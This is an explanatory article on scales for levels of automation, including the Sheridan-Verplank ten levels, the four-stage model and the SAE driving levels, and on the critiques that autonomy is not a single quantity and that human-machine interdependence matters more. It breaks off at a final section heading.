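# Critiques of one-dimensional levels of automation

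## The scales: ten levels, four stages and the SAE levels

A level of automation is a numbered step on a scale from a job that a person does alone to a job that a machine does alone. Engineers, regulators and carmakers use such scales to describe with one number how people and machines divide the work. Two scales are used almost everywhere. Two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew up the first, which has ten levels, in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea machines. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, publishes the second, which has six levels, for cars. Critics argue that autonomy is not a single quantity, that people and machines depend on each other at every level, and that analysing this dependence describes control better than a number does. This matters in practice because many machines can now change how much of a job they do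 while they are running, and somebody has to specify how a person keeps control when that happens.

People were grading automation before either scale existed. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* covers proposals from the end of the 1950s onward. But later authors usually cite the 1978 scale as the first, and most of the criticism starts with it.

### Ten levels for undersea work

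Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviews how people control underwater machines from a distance. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm with sensors and motors that a person operates remotely. The report covers search, object recovery and manipulation, along with control hardware, programming languages for mechanical arms and theories of operator performance. Its well-known ten-level scale takes up three of the 188 pages.

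Human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth. Remote arms could go deeper, but they were clumsy, and video cameras showed little in murky water. Many undersea jobs also differed each time, so a fixed automatic routine was no use. A fully autonomous robot would have been the obvious answer, but Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody yet had one or knew how to build one. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), a critical essay that goes back to the original report, describes the two proposals that followed. One was to use intermediate levels of automation, which would bring some of the benefits of autonomy before full autonomy was possible. The other was supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them.

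*Human control of AI systems* lists a sequence of five jobs for the person in supervisory control: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring the automatic action, intervening when the work is finished or goes wrong, and learning from the experience. For example, an operator could use special buttons to teach a manipulator arm, then under development in the same MIT laboratory, to grip a nut, turn it half a revolution and pull. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated the turn; if not, it moved on to the next part of the job. The operator could later start the whole routine with one button and take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

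Between steering such an arm by hand and leaving it to itself lie many possible arrangements, and the ten levels were a description of that space of design options. Most later works reproduce them in a shortened form that dates from 2000. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lays out the complete set of options.
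3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts on its own and always reports to the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts on its own and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts on its own and reports only if it decides to.
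10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The levels are ordered up to level 5 by how much of the choosing the computer does, and from level 6 by how little opportunity the person has to object or even to find out what the computer has done.

The wording of the scale varies between publications. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) says that at the lowest levels of the 1978 version, the person does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. Even the bottom of the original scale therefore involved a computer, which makes sense for a person controlling a remote arm. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for oil and gas engineers, gives a revised scale with eight levels instead of ten.

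The original was a table. Its wording differed from the short list's, and its title limited it to the decisions that a person and a computer make in "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing which bolt to grip next and gripping it. Level 10 therefore described a computer handling one such step by itself, not a whole salvage operation or voyage.

For each level, the table's three columns gave a description of the interaction, the human's functions and the computer's functions. Arrows between the second and third columns showed which function led to which. According to a footnote, other variations were possible.

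The elements of Sheridan and Verplank's diagrams are requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party about it. At level 1, the person gets the options, selects one and starts the action. To illustrate a higher level, Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6 and add the reporting functions of level 8, so that all the elements appear together. In this version, the person requests options and the computer gets them. The person then requests a choice and the computer selects an action. The computer starts the action once the person approves, and reports what happened if the person later asks.

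The short list keeps little more than the first column. All ten of its entries, in the common English wording, begin with the words "The computer". The person turns up in them as someone who approves, vetoes or receives a report, but the human's own column has gone, and the arrows with it. A reader who knows only the list sees what the machine does at level 3, and cannot see that in the fuller scheme somebody first had to ask for the options. (PetroWiki's eight steps put a little of this back: in the second, the human asks the computer for suggestions and chooses among them.)

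Sheridan and Verplank predicted that as computers improved, they would replace some human functions and make greater demands on others. The need for good interaction between humans and computers would therefore "increase, not diminish", they wrote in a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A scale for a single decision doesn't show how to grade a system that gathers data, interprets it, recommends something and then acts. One answer was to divide the work into functions before grading it. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, used four: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each level assigns these functions differently to the human, the computer or both. Endsley and Kaber wanted intermediate levels to keep operators involved enough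 to retain situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of a system's current state and of what it will do next.

The best-known division came a year later from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, with the co-author of the 1978 scale among its three authors. They started from a simple account of how people process information. A person senses something, works out what it means, decides what to do and responds. To each of these corresponds something that a machine can do, and the result is four stages of automation:

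- **Information acquisition**: sensing and registering data.
- **Information analysis**: drawing inferences from the data, for instance a prediction.
- **Decision and action selection**: choosing among alternatives.
- **Action implementation**: carrying out the choice.

A system can have a different level of automation in each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a display for air traffic controllers might collect aircraft positions and predict which two aircraft will come too close, but suggest no remedy and leave the controller to radio the pilots. It would be highly automated in the first two stages and hardly automated in the last two. Its profile would have four values, one for each stage, whereas it would have a single value on the 1978 scale.

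Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They argued that the choice needs care because automation changes the work left to people and can give them new coordination tasks. A designer should therefore pick a provisional type and level of automation and first ask how it affects the performance of the people who work with it. The designer then considers other criteria, including the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

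Four values are harder to compare than one. A researcher who wants to know whether people do worse after a breakdown when the machine had been doing more of the work needs a definition of "more" that covers all four stages. Degree of automation provides one by turning the four-part profile back into a position on a single line. The degree rises as automation reaches later stages, and also as the level rises within a stage. If the designers of the air traffic display add a function that recommends a change of course, the degree goes up because automation now reaches the decision stage. It goes up again if the computer sends the new course to the aircraft by itself.

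Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, explains the origins of the stages and levels and defends the trade-off model that rests on this ranking. The routine-failure trade-off is the hypothesis that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. Researchers use the degree of automation mainly for this hypothesis, which requires an order from less to more automation.

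### The SAE levels

The scale the public knows is the one for cars, SAE standard J3016, first issued in January 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is meant to let people describe driving features in consistent terms. It covers only systems that perform part or all of the driving task "on a sustained basis". This excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role.

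Four questions are enough to tell the SAE levels apart. Who steers, and who accelerates and brakes? Who watches the road and responds to what happens there? Who is the fallback, taking over the driving or bringing the car to safety when the system fails or reaches its limits? And does the system work only within a limited operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for?

| Level and SAE name | Steering, accelerating and braking | Watching the road | Fallback | Operational design domain |
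|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one of the two (steering, or accelerating and braking); driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over on request | Limited |
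| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Each level in the table differs from the one above it by one main change. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is Level 1. Adding a function that steers along the lane makes the combination Level 2, and the driver must still watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system watches the road, and the person may attend to something else but must respond when the system requests help. A Level 4 system must work without that response, so if something goes wrong it has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their domain: a Level 4 taxi may be confined to one city and to fair weather, whereas a Level 5 car would have to drive on any road and in any conditions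 that a human driver could manage. SAE adds several caveats, including that a level applies to a feature while it is in use and not to the car.

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *Technology and Society*, trace the SAE levels to two schemes from 2013. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defined five levels, from 0 for no automation to 4 for full automation, and focused mainly on the human operator's role in safety-critical control functions. An expert group of BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, defined levels from "driver only" to "full automation". A fully automated car in the German scheme would detect when it had reached the limits of its system and return to a condition of minimal risk, so it was not expected to drive everywhere.

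The SAE task force largely adopted the German scheme, but renamed its top category "High Automation" and added Level 5 above it for cars whose automation is not limited to particular conditions. These two levels together correspond to NHTSA's highest level, which covered any vehicle that could handle all safety-critical tasks without oversight. The task force also defined the driving task precisely and specified that engineers automate this task, not the vehicle.

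Revisions in 2016 and 2018 tripled the document's length but left the structure of the levels much the same. They also replaced the term "system capability" with "operational design domain". The domain can include limits on weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. The levels indicate only whether such limits exist, so two Level 4 systems can have entirely different ones.

Like cars, passenger railways have their own scale, which has four Grades of Automation. Railways use it on lines where the surroundings are much easier to constrain than a public street.

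### Changing the level during operation

All these scales describe an arrangement between human and machine that a designer could fix permanently. Many systems need more flexibility. For example, a mechanical arm may work well alone in clear water but need a human operator when the water turns cloudy. Adjustable autonomy allows the division of work or authority between human and machine to change during operation. Similar ideas are called sliding autonomy, adaptive automation and dynamic task allocation. "Autonomy" can mean how far a machine can do a task without help or how far it is free from outside control, and these methods usually adjust the second.

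The 1978 report had already distinguished two ways of combining human and machine. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, return to its definitions, under which control is shared when both work on the same task at the same time and traded when they work on it at different times. One car can combine the two. If the steering wheel gently pushes the driver's hands toward the middle of the lane, the driver and the car share control of the steering. If adaptive cruise control is also on, the driver has traded control of speed to the car and can take it back. Control can be traded when the driver presses a button, an emergency occurs, a new phase of the task begins, or the driver shows signs of distraction.

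Supervisory control was static in its first form. The designer settled what the machine would do, and the person then supervised it. When researchers began to look for ways to vary the allocation from one situation to another, they already had a numbered, ordered list of possible arrangements, so it was natural to describe changes as movement up and down a scale. Adjusting autonomy could then mean choosing a level from the list during operation instead of at design time. A machine at level 5, which waits for approval, would move to level 6 when its operator was busy and drop to level 4 when the operator wanted to decide. The 2000 model also allowed the level within each stage to vary with the demands of the situation. Johnson and colleagues describe this family of methods as requiring the system to decide during operation which functions to automate and to what level.

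Mixed-initiative interaction starts from a different idea, that each party contributes what it does best and either the human or the machine can start an exchange. The computer scientist James Allen still proposed a set of numbered levels for it in a 1999 article.

Organisations use the ten levels to judge how much control people have over a machine, as well as how much the machine does; *Human control of AI systems* calls the scale a widely adopted classification for that purpose. Meaningful human control is a different requirement. A system meets it if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people concerned, and if its actions can be traced to people who understand both the system and their responsibility for it. A person who presses "approve" without understanding what the machine is about to do does not satisfy the second condition, even though the machine waits for permission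 as level 5 prescribes.

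## The argument that autonomy is not a single quantity

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that the word "autonomy" conflates two quantities. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can do a task without help, and self-directedness is its freedom to begin, change or stop the work. An undersea arm that is good at gripping and turning a nut, but must wait for permission before every turn, is self-sufficient at that task with little self-directedness. They find both senses in everyday speech. A French speaker calls a person *autonome* who can live independently, while an "autonomous region" governs itself, whether or not it is self-sufficient. Researchers use the word just as loosely. In one book on software agents, one chapter measured autonomy by an agent's independence from its surroundings or group, while another held that an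 autonomous agent must generate its own goals.

A machine can have a high or low level of each quantity, which gives four combinations. Bradshaw and colleagues identify a typical problem for each.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine acts freely in situations it cannot handle | Capable but not understood: the machine works well alone, and people cannot follow what it does |
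| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: the machine can do little, and people must do or direct most of the work | Under-reliance: the machine could do more than people allow |

Bradshaw and colleagues give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. The rovers could do some things on their own, but a mistake on Mars could be very expensive and NASA did not fully trust the software, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. The example shows that what a machine can do on its own may differ from what it is allowed to do on its own. It doesn't show that NASA was wrong to be cautious, since Bradshaw and colleagues also say that people commonly restrict a machine when an error could be disastrous.

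Designers usually try to give a machine more freedom as it becomes more competent. If they always succeeded, a single number could describe both quantities. They fail when they give a machine more freedom than it can handle (over-trust) or less than it could use (under-reliance). An average of competence and freedom would give the same middling score to a rover that engineers hold back and to a machine allowed to act beyond its abilities, although the first error wastes a capability and the second may kill someone.

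Even a good balance of skill and freedom leaves a problem in the top right of the table. Machines there can work capably while giving people no sign of what they are doing or will do next, which David Woods, one of the four authors, calls "strong silent automation". Two dimensions are too few to capture this problem, because a machine that is both skilled and free can be either easy or hard to follow.

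### Three answers for one machine

Johnson and colleagues apply the same distinction to level 6 of the 1978 scale. A level-6 machine would count as semi-autonomous by its number, since six out of ten is near the middle. It would count as fully autonomous if autonomy means self-sufficiency, because it gets the options, selects one and carries it out without help. It would have no autonomy if autonomy means self-directedness, because it does each of these things only at a person's direction.

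The answer "no autonomy" depends on how Johnson and colleagues redrew level six, where a person must approve the action. In the familiar short list, the machine goes ahead at that level unless the person vetoes in time. This gives it some freedom, though not much, so "no autonomy" is too strong. The other two answers still differ in either version, because a machine that can do the whole task by itself gets a score of six.

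A defender of the scale could reply that it was never about competence, since Sheridan and Verplank graded how a person and a computer share a decision, and they wrote "automation", not "autonomy". On this reading, the scale measures something close to self-directedness and assumes that the computer can do its part. That is reasonable, but it rules out the common use of a high level as a sign that a machine is capable.

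### Doing the work and dealing with each other

The scale also combines two kinds of activity, a mixture that Johnson and colleagues call "apples and oranges". Getting options, selecting an action and starting it are task work, which someone must do to complete the job. Requesting options, approving an action and telling the other party what happened are teamwork, and they are needed only because two parties are involved.

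Levels 7, 8 and 9 illustrate the problem because they differ only in when the computer reports to the person. A machine that moves from level 7 to level 9 gains no skill and does no more of the task. It only becomes harder to supervise, yet it ranks two levels higher on the scale.

The four-stage model of 2000 dealt with part of this problem by treating analysing data and acting on it as different functions. Johnson and colleagues grant that the four stages show how functions differ, but object that the model still leaves out how they depend on one another.

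A sequence of steps also hides what the person must do while the computer is working. In the full description of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". To stop an action, a person must watch the computer as it works and have some way to intervene, but the 1978 list of functions does not include "stop". Johnson and colleagues suggest that this function was overlooked because the scheme lays the work out as a series of turns, when the person and the machine are both busy at once.

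### Whether the levels are in order

Numbering levels of automation is only useful if a higher number means more of something, and Johnson and colleagues doubt that it does. If the party that gathers the options can filter them, and the chooser has no other way to find out what was available, the filtering may matter more than the choice, even though gathering options seems like a lesser task than choosing among them.

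Suppose that a controller has forty possible course changes for an aircraft. One computer shows three of them and conceals the rest, which puts it at level 3. Another recommends a single course change and leaves all forty on the screen, which puts it at level 4. The second computer has the higher level, but the controller who uses it can still pick any of the forty. The first controller can pick only from what the computer let through. (The second design arguably combines levels 2 and 4. Sheridan and Verplank's footnote allowed for such variations, but a variation has no place in the order.)

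Johnson and colleagues also say that whether starting an action counts for more than telling somebody about it probably depends on what the machine is starting and what it has to report. A computer that turns on a lamp by itself has less influence than one that decides whether to mention a leak.

With ten levels in each of the four stages, there are 10,000 possible profiles, and most pairs of them have no clear order. One profile is plainly more automated than another if its level is at least as high in every stage and higher in at least one. Suppose two profiles are picked at random, with all profiles equally likely. In any single stage, the chance that the first profile's level is at least as high as the second's is 55%, because the two levels tie in 10 of the 100 possible pairs and the first is higher in 45. The chance that this holds in all four stages is 0.55⁴, or about 9%, and the chance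 that the second profile is at least as high throughout is the same. Together these make about 18%, so in about 82% of random pairs each profile is higher than the other in at least one stage, and the pair has no order.

Suppose two systems are scored on how much they automate each of four stages, which are gathering data, interpreting it, deciding and acting. A system with the profile (9, 9, 2, 2) gathers and interprets nearly all the data and leaves the decision and the action mostly to a person. A system with the profile (3, 3, 7, 7) leaves most of the gathering and interpreting to a person but does much of the deciding and acting. To rank the two by overall autonomy, somebody has to decide how much each stage counts.

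| Profile | All stages count equally | Last two stages count double |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 9, 2, 2) | 22 | 26 |
| (3, 3, 7, 7) | 20 | 34 |

The first system is more automated if all stages count equally, but the second is more automated if decisions and actions count double. The ranking reverses once decisions and actions count more than 1.2 times as much as the first two stages. The choice of weights depends on the purpose of the comparison, not on any property of the machines. An employer who wants to know how many analysts the system replaces may well give more weight to the early stages, while a safety inspector who worries about unwanted actions will give more to the late ones.

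The 82% overstates how often the problem arises in practice, because levels in different stages tend to rise together and real systems are therefore not spread evenly over the 10,000 profiles. A computer that chooses an action by itself, for example, generally needs data that it has gathered and interpreted by itself. If the first two stages always shared one level and the last two shared another, there would be only 100 profiles, and about 41% of pairs would have no order. If all four stages always had the same level, every pair would have an order.

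An experimenter can also avoid the problem by comparing designs that differ only by addition, such as the air traffic display with and without a recommended course. The display with the recommendation is at least as automated in every stage, whatever the weights. Degree of automation works best for comparisons of this kind. It doesn't specify how many levels of analysis equal one level of action, so it can't definitively rank the two systems in the table. Experiments can test whether people's performance follows the ranking where it does apply.

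### Autonomous at what?

Whether a machine counts as fully autonomous depends on the task, and almost any machine does if the task is small enough. In the Urban Challenge, a driverless race that the US military research agency DARPA organised, vehicles had to find their way over a set course. A vehicle that managed it was fully autonomous at that task but, as Johnson and colleagues point out, might still have been far from able to go to a shop and fetch the groceries. Other entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. They look semi-autonomous if the task is the race, but fully autonomous if the task is to follow an empty road.

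Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate the point with a household thermostat, which regulates a room unaided for years but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Similarly, a Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, but he relies on his team for things no individual can do, and the team relies on the rest of the navy. On this view, autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation, so a number assigned to the machine alone is incomplete.

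The SAE levels partly address this objection by defining the driving task and using operational design domains. A claim such as "Level 4 in this city, in dry weather, below 50 kilometres an hour" is definite enough to test because it ties the level to a specific task and set of conditions.

The ten-level scale also had a narrow scope, a single decision. Later researchers applied it to all the activity of large teams of people and machines, which Johnson and colleagues consider far beyond that scope. The scale becomes hard to apply as soon as a machine does several things at once. A surveillance drone might steer between waypoints at level 8, recommend where to point its camera at level 4, and let its operator alone decide whether to leave the area, at level 1. Its overall level could be the highest of these, the lowest, or the average, which is a little over 4 and describes none of the three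 functions.

### Why the Defense Science Board advised dropping levels

This difficulty had practical consequences for the US military, which was buying many such drones. In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent scientific advice, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the Department of Defense, found them of little help in design, and recommended that the department abandon levels.

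The task force thought the armed forces used too little automation. It listed automatic take-off and landing, route planning and automatic return after a lost radio link among the proven functions they neglected. Small drones, for instance, often took two people each, one to fly and one to watch the video, although existing software could have let one part-time operator look after several.

The task force objected that the armed services had turned the levels into planning roadmaps, in which a programme advances by building a machine of the next level up. According to the task force, the levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but planners misread them as stages of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a mission consists of many functions that change as it goes on. Several run at the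 same time, and each may divide the work between the human and the computer differently, so a system can be at more than one level at once.

The task force also thought that such roadmaps did harm by drawing programmers' attention to the machine's functions and away from the displays and tools that let an operator check whether the machine is following the mission's priorities. The resulting designs worked in expected conditions but failed in unexpected ones, and the services filled the gaps with more staff. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol of unmanned aircraft. The extra data from the Predator drone required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of that data reached soldiers on foot.

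These figures show that an aircraft's autonomy is a poor guide to how much human work it needs. They are weaker evidence against levels, because the Defense Science Board attributes the 170 people to a demand for patrols that had outgrown the system's designed capacity, and it does not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. Its conclusion is the judgement of experts who had heard briefings and visited sites. The report still calls autonomy "a continuum" that runs from complete human control to high-level supervision, but it rejects dividing that continuum into steps and giving a whole vehicle one place on it.

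Instead of levels, the task force proposed that designers examine a system from three sides. The first is who uses the automation, from the operator of a single vehicle to the mission commander. The second is how the division of work changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and the return. The third is a set of five trade-offs, such as the one between performing best in expected conditions and adapting to surprises. This takes more work than assigning a level, but it makes designers write down decisions that, in the task force's experience, programmes had often made without noticing.

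Bradshaw and colleagues, writing a year later, quote the task force with approval and add that a designer who knows a system should be at level 5 still doesn't know what to build. Johnson and colleagues had made the same criticism of the 2000 model, which tells designers to choose a level and then evaluate how people perform with it. They thought this amounted to little more than building one version, trying it, building another and comparing the two.

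### The defence of levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted an issue to the dispute. David Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on the 1999 scale, wrote the lead article, and other specialists responded. Kaber conceded a good deal, including that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some criticisms that Kaber's article discusses, including that designers should not use some levels at all and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

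*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes Kaber's 2018 article as a call to describe how people respond to each level of automation, so that researchers could build detailed design frameworks from those descriptions. Kaber used the SAE scale as an example. In Kaber's version, Level 3 gives the human more to do, particularly in navigating, monitoring the surroundings, and monitoring the system and intervening. SAE's own Level 3 lets the person stop watching the road until the system alerts them to intervene. The added detail therefore produced a second Level 3 with different demands on the driver, and a reader given only the number cannot tell which is meant.

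Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answer Kaber's two reasons for keeping levels. Kaber's first reason is that levels are handy. Jamieson and Skraaning ask how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, and whether anybody should use it to design equipment on which lives depend. Kaber's second reason is that designers have nothing better, so researchers should be slow to discard levels. Jamieson and Skraaning call this argument false and think it delays the search for alternatives. Kaber also describes the modelling of levels as still in its infancy, to which they reply that the infancy has lasted 65 years. They quote a 1963 warning that a science stuck in a dead end despite hard work probably has faulty concepts rather than too few facts.

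They also doubt that finer levels would help. Researchers could define separate scales for each stage or function of a system and let the level vary with circumstances. But the more closely such a scheme fits real systems, the closer it comes to describing each arrangement individually, and the less useful it is for general prediction, which was the purpose of having levels. A level specified in as much detail as Kaber wanted is in effect a short list of duties labelled with a number.

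Kaber still has a point that this reply doesn't fully answer. Engineers with deadlines have to use something, and a rough scale that leads them to ask who approves an action is better than not asking. The claim that nothing better existed is harder to accept. Johnson and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2011, a table of what each party depends on the other for, though it would take evidence to show whether it was better.

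Other contributors took positions in between. Wickens argued that simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns about design. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) supports Kaber's position and calls for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and more field research. John Lee thought that several perspectives might serve designers better than fine-tuning the single perspective of "who does what". Jamieson and Skraaning gave practical examples of what that perspective misses. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one representing them all, and whether a crew member should talk to an agent privately or with the whole crew listening. They found no useful guidance on either question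 in the research on levels. They also cautioned critics that a theory built on teamwork or trust alone would be just as narrow.

Sheridan, whose name is on the original scale, expressed surprise in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". According to *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), he wrote in the 2018 issue that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and gave the categories that US regulators use for cars as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. He doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

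If levels are only descriptions, much of the criticism applies to the people who misused them and not to the scale. But some still applies to the scale, because levels 7 to 9 are out of order and mix different things, whether or not anyone uses them for design.

The value of a short label holds up best against these critiques. SAE offers its levels as an aid to clear communication, and says that they are not a specification and impose no requirements. A label always leaves something out, but this does no harm when the people using it already agree on the rest. Two engineers working on the same lane-keeping feature for the same roads can say "Level 2" and understand each other, while a buyer who hears it in a showroom doesn't know what the engineers left unsaid. Canellas and Haga add that the names of the SAE levels, from "No Driving Automation" to "Full Driving Automation", all describe what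 the automation does, not what the person has to do.

### Two dimensions instead of one

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) plots human control on one axis and computer automation on the other. On a single line from human control to automation, every gain in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman, a computer scientist who acknowledges having included that line in a textbook, calls the trade-off unnecessary. With two axes, a design can score high on both control and automation.

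One of the examples is a phone camera, which automatically sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands and poor light. The user sees the picture before taking it, decides when to take it, and can touch the screen to move the focus if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. This arrangement doesn't fit well anywhere on the ten-level scale, because the camera acts without the user's approval, as at level 7 or above, but the user can correct it at any moment.

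Pain relief devices used after surgery illustrate all four corners of the diagram. A simple drip that delivers a fixed amount has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that chooses the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors has more automation but still gives the patient no control. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control with little automation beyond a lock that blocks another dose for some minutes and limits the total over several hours. In the design that Shneiderman prefers, the patient squeezes the trigger, software calculates a suitable dose, and the device displays the reason for limiting the medicine. Staff at a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of such pumps.

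Not everything should combine high human control with high automation. An airbag needs high automation and low human control because it has to inflate before anybody could approve it. Playing the piano calls for high human control and low automation because people do it for the sake of doing it themselves. Shneiderman also marks danger zones at the edges. Excessive automation includes the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, which relied on a single sensor and which the pilots' manual did not mention. Excessive human control includes a car that a drunk driver can start.

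The second axis fully answers the objection that automation and control are not opposite ends of a single scale. A designer who assumes they are will overlook designs that combine high levels of both, such as the camera. The other objections are harder to answer.

Shneiderman's automation axis resembles self-sufficiency, one meaning of autonomy, and his human control axis looks like the opposite of self-directedness, the other meaning. A design that is high on both axes would then be a capable machine that people allow little freedom to direct itself. Shneiderman recommends this combination, but Bradshaw and colleagues call it under-reliance. The two views are compatible if "control" has more than one meaning. NASA's engineers controlled the rovers by directing them in detail, while the phone's owner controls the camera by seeing what it does, correcting it occasionally and otherwise leaving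 it alone. But then the control axis combines directing, seeing and correcting in a single quantity, just as the ten levels combine task work with teamwork.

The axis also doesn't specify whose control it measures. With the pain pump, the patient decides when to request a dose, the software sets the amount, and the hospital sets the limits. Giving the hospital more control could leave the patient with less, yet both count as human control.

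The ordering problem shrinks but remains. If each axis had ten steps and designs were spread evenly, about 41% of pairs would have no order, as with the paired stages above. That matters less for Shneiderman, who wants designers to aim for a region rather than rank every product. But a design's position in the diagram still doesn't separate good designs from bad ones. The airbag and the Boeing software both combine high automation with low human control. One is acceptable and the other deadly because of factors the diagram leaves out, namely how well the makers tested the system, whether it depended on one sensor, and whether the people on board knew it was there.

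A product's position on both axes also depends on how someone defines the task. A phone camera is highly automated at setting the exposure but not automated at all at choosing a subject. No one can yet say exactly where a product belongs on the diagram, and Shneiderman names objective, task-specific measures of control and autonomy as an important subject for research. Until such measures exist, the diagram is a good way to prompt ideas, since it leads designers who plan to add automation to consider what control they could add with it.

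Johnson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the failure of the single scale, and recommend thinking of autonomy in several task-specific dimensions, whose number depends on the job. They also want machines that work more like teammates. Shneiderman disagrees, arguing that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners" and should support what people do. The two sides may be closer in practice than their vocabulary suggests. The pain pump, for example, relies on the patient to squeeze the trigger because its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels, and the patient relies on the pump to prevent an overdose.

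## Dependence between human and machine, and how to analyse it

A pain pump's level of automation doesn't show what the pump and the patient need from each other. Johnson and colleagues argue that a machine and the people around it need things from each other at every level, and that a designer learns more about how the work will go by listing these needs than by picking a level.

The claim is easy to accept in the middle of the ten-level scale, where a person and a computer exchange options and approvals, and harder at the ends. At level 1 of the short list the computer gives no help, but an operator who steers an undersea arm by hand still needs its camera picture, and the arm does nothing without the operator's commands. At level 10 the computer disregards the person, but somebody gave it the job and bears the consequences.

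NASA came close to level 10 with Remote Agent, software for directing unmanned spacecraft on distant missions. Commands from Earth could arrive too late to deal with an urgent problem, so NASA designed the software to work without a person in the loop. Bradshaw and colleagues, who cite the case, accept that designers sometimes have good reason to minimise human involvement, as in some factory jobs. They also point out that people had crucial roles in nearly all of the most demanding deployments up to 2013, including military drones, planetary rovers and disaster robots. It is therefore safer to treat dependence at every level as a working assumption than as a law, because a designer may look for it and find very little.

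### Level 6 from both sides

In 2011, Johnson and colleagues drew a version of level 6 with four exchanges, each pairing one human function with one computer function. For each exchange, they listed what the human and the computer might need from each other.

| Exchange | What the human needs from the computer | What the computer needs from the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human requests options; computer gets them | Its status and availability | The request; the state of the surroundings and of the supervisor |
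| Human requests a choice; computer selects an action | The list of options, their ranking, and the factors that affect the choice | The request; the human's preferences |
| Human approves; computer starts the action | An action to approve, the reasons for it, and the computer's confidence in it | The approval; any constraints on the activity |
| Human asks for a report; computer gives it | The status of the action and the surroundings, and an estimate of progress | What to report, when, how and to whom |

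Suppose a computer is helping an air traffic controller route an aircraft around a storm. The controller needs a course to approve, but approval is a formality unless the controller also knows the reasons for that course and the computer's confidence in it. The computer needs the controller's approval and information about constraints, such as airspace that the military has just closed.

The arrows in the 1978 table already showed how requests and approvals lead to the computer's actions. Johnson and colleagues added most of the other entries as examples of what such a job might involve, and the list would differ for another job. Some needs are strict, such as the approval the computer must have before it can start, while others are optional, such as the controller's request for a report afterwards, which the aircraft does not need in order to turn.

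In these exchanges, only the human can request options, and only the computer can report. Johnson and colleagues infer that the human is a supervisor who starts the activity and has an implied obligation to monitor it, a duty that is missing from the level's description.

If the computer instead selects an action as soon as it has the options, without waiting for a request, this saves the controller a step. But Johnson and colleagues point out that the controller can no longer direct the work at that point, or see the options before the computer chooses among them. A controller who knows that the aircraft is short of fuel might have ruled out the long detours at that stage. Under this arrangement, the controller cannot use this knowledge until the computer proposes a course, and can then only accept or refuse that course.

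The short list has no entry for who asks for the selection, so the machine could be at the same level before and after the change. Listing the needs shows the difference but doesn't settle the design. The designer can avoid one of the two drawbacks by leaving all the options on the screen while the computer selects. The other drawback comes with the change itself, and how much it matters depends on how often the controller knows something the computer doesn't.

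### Why automating one step changes the others

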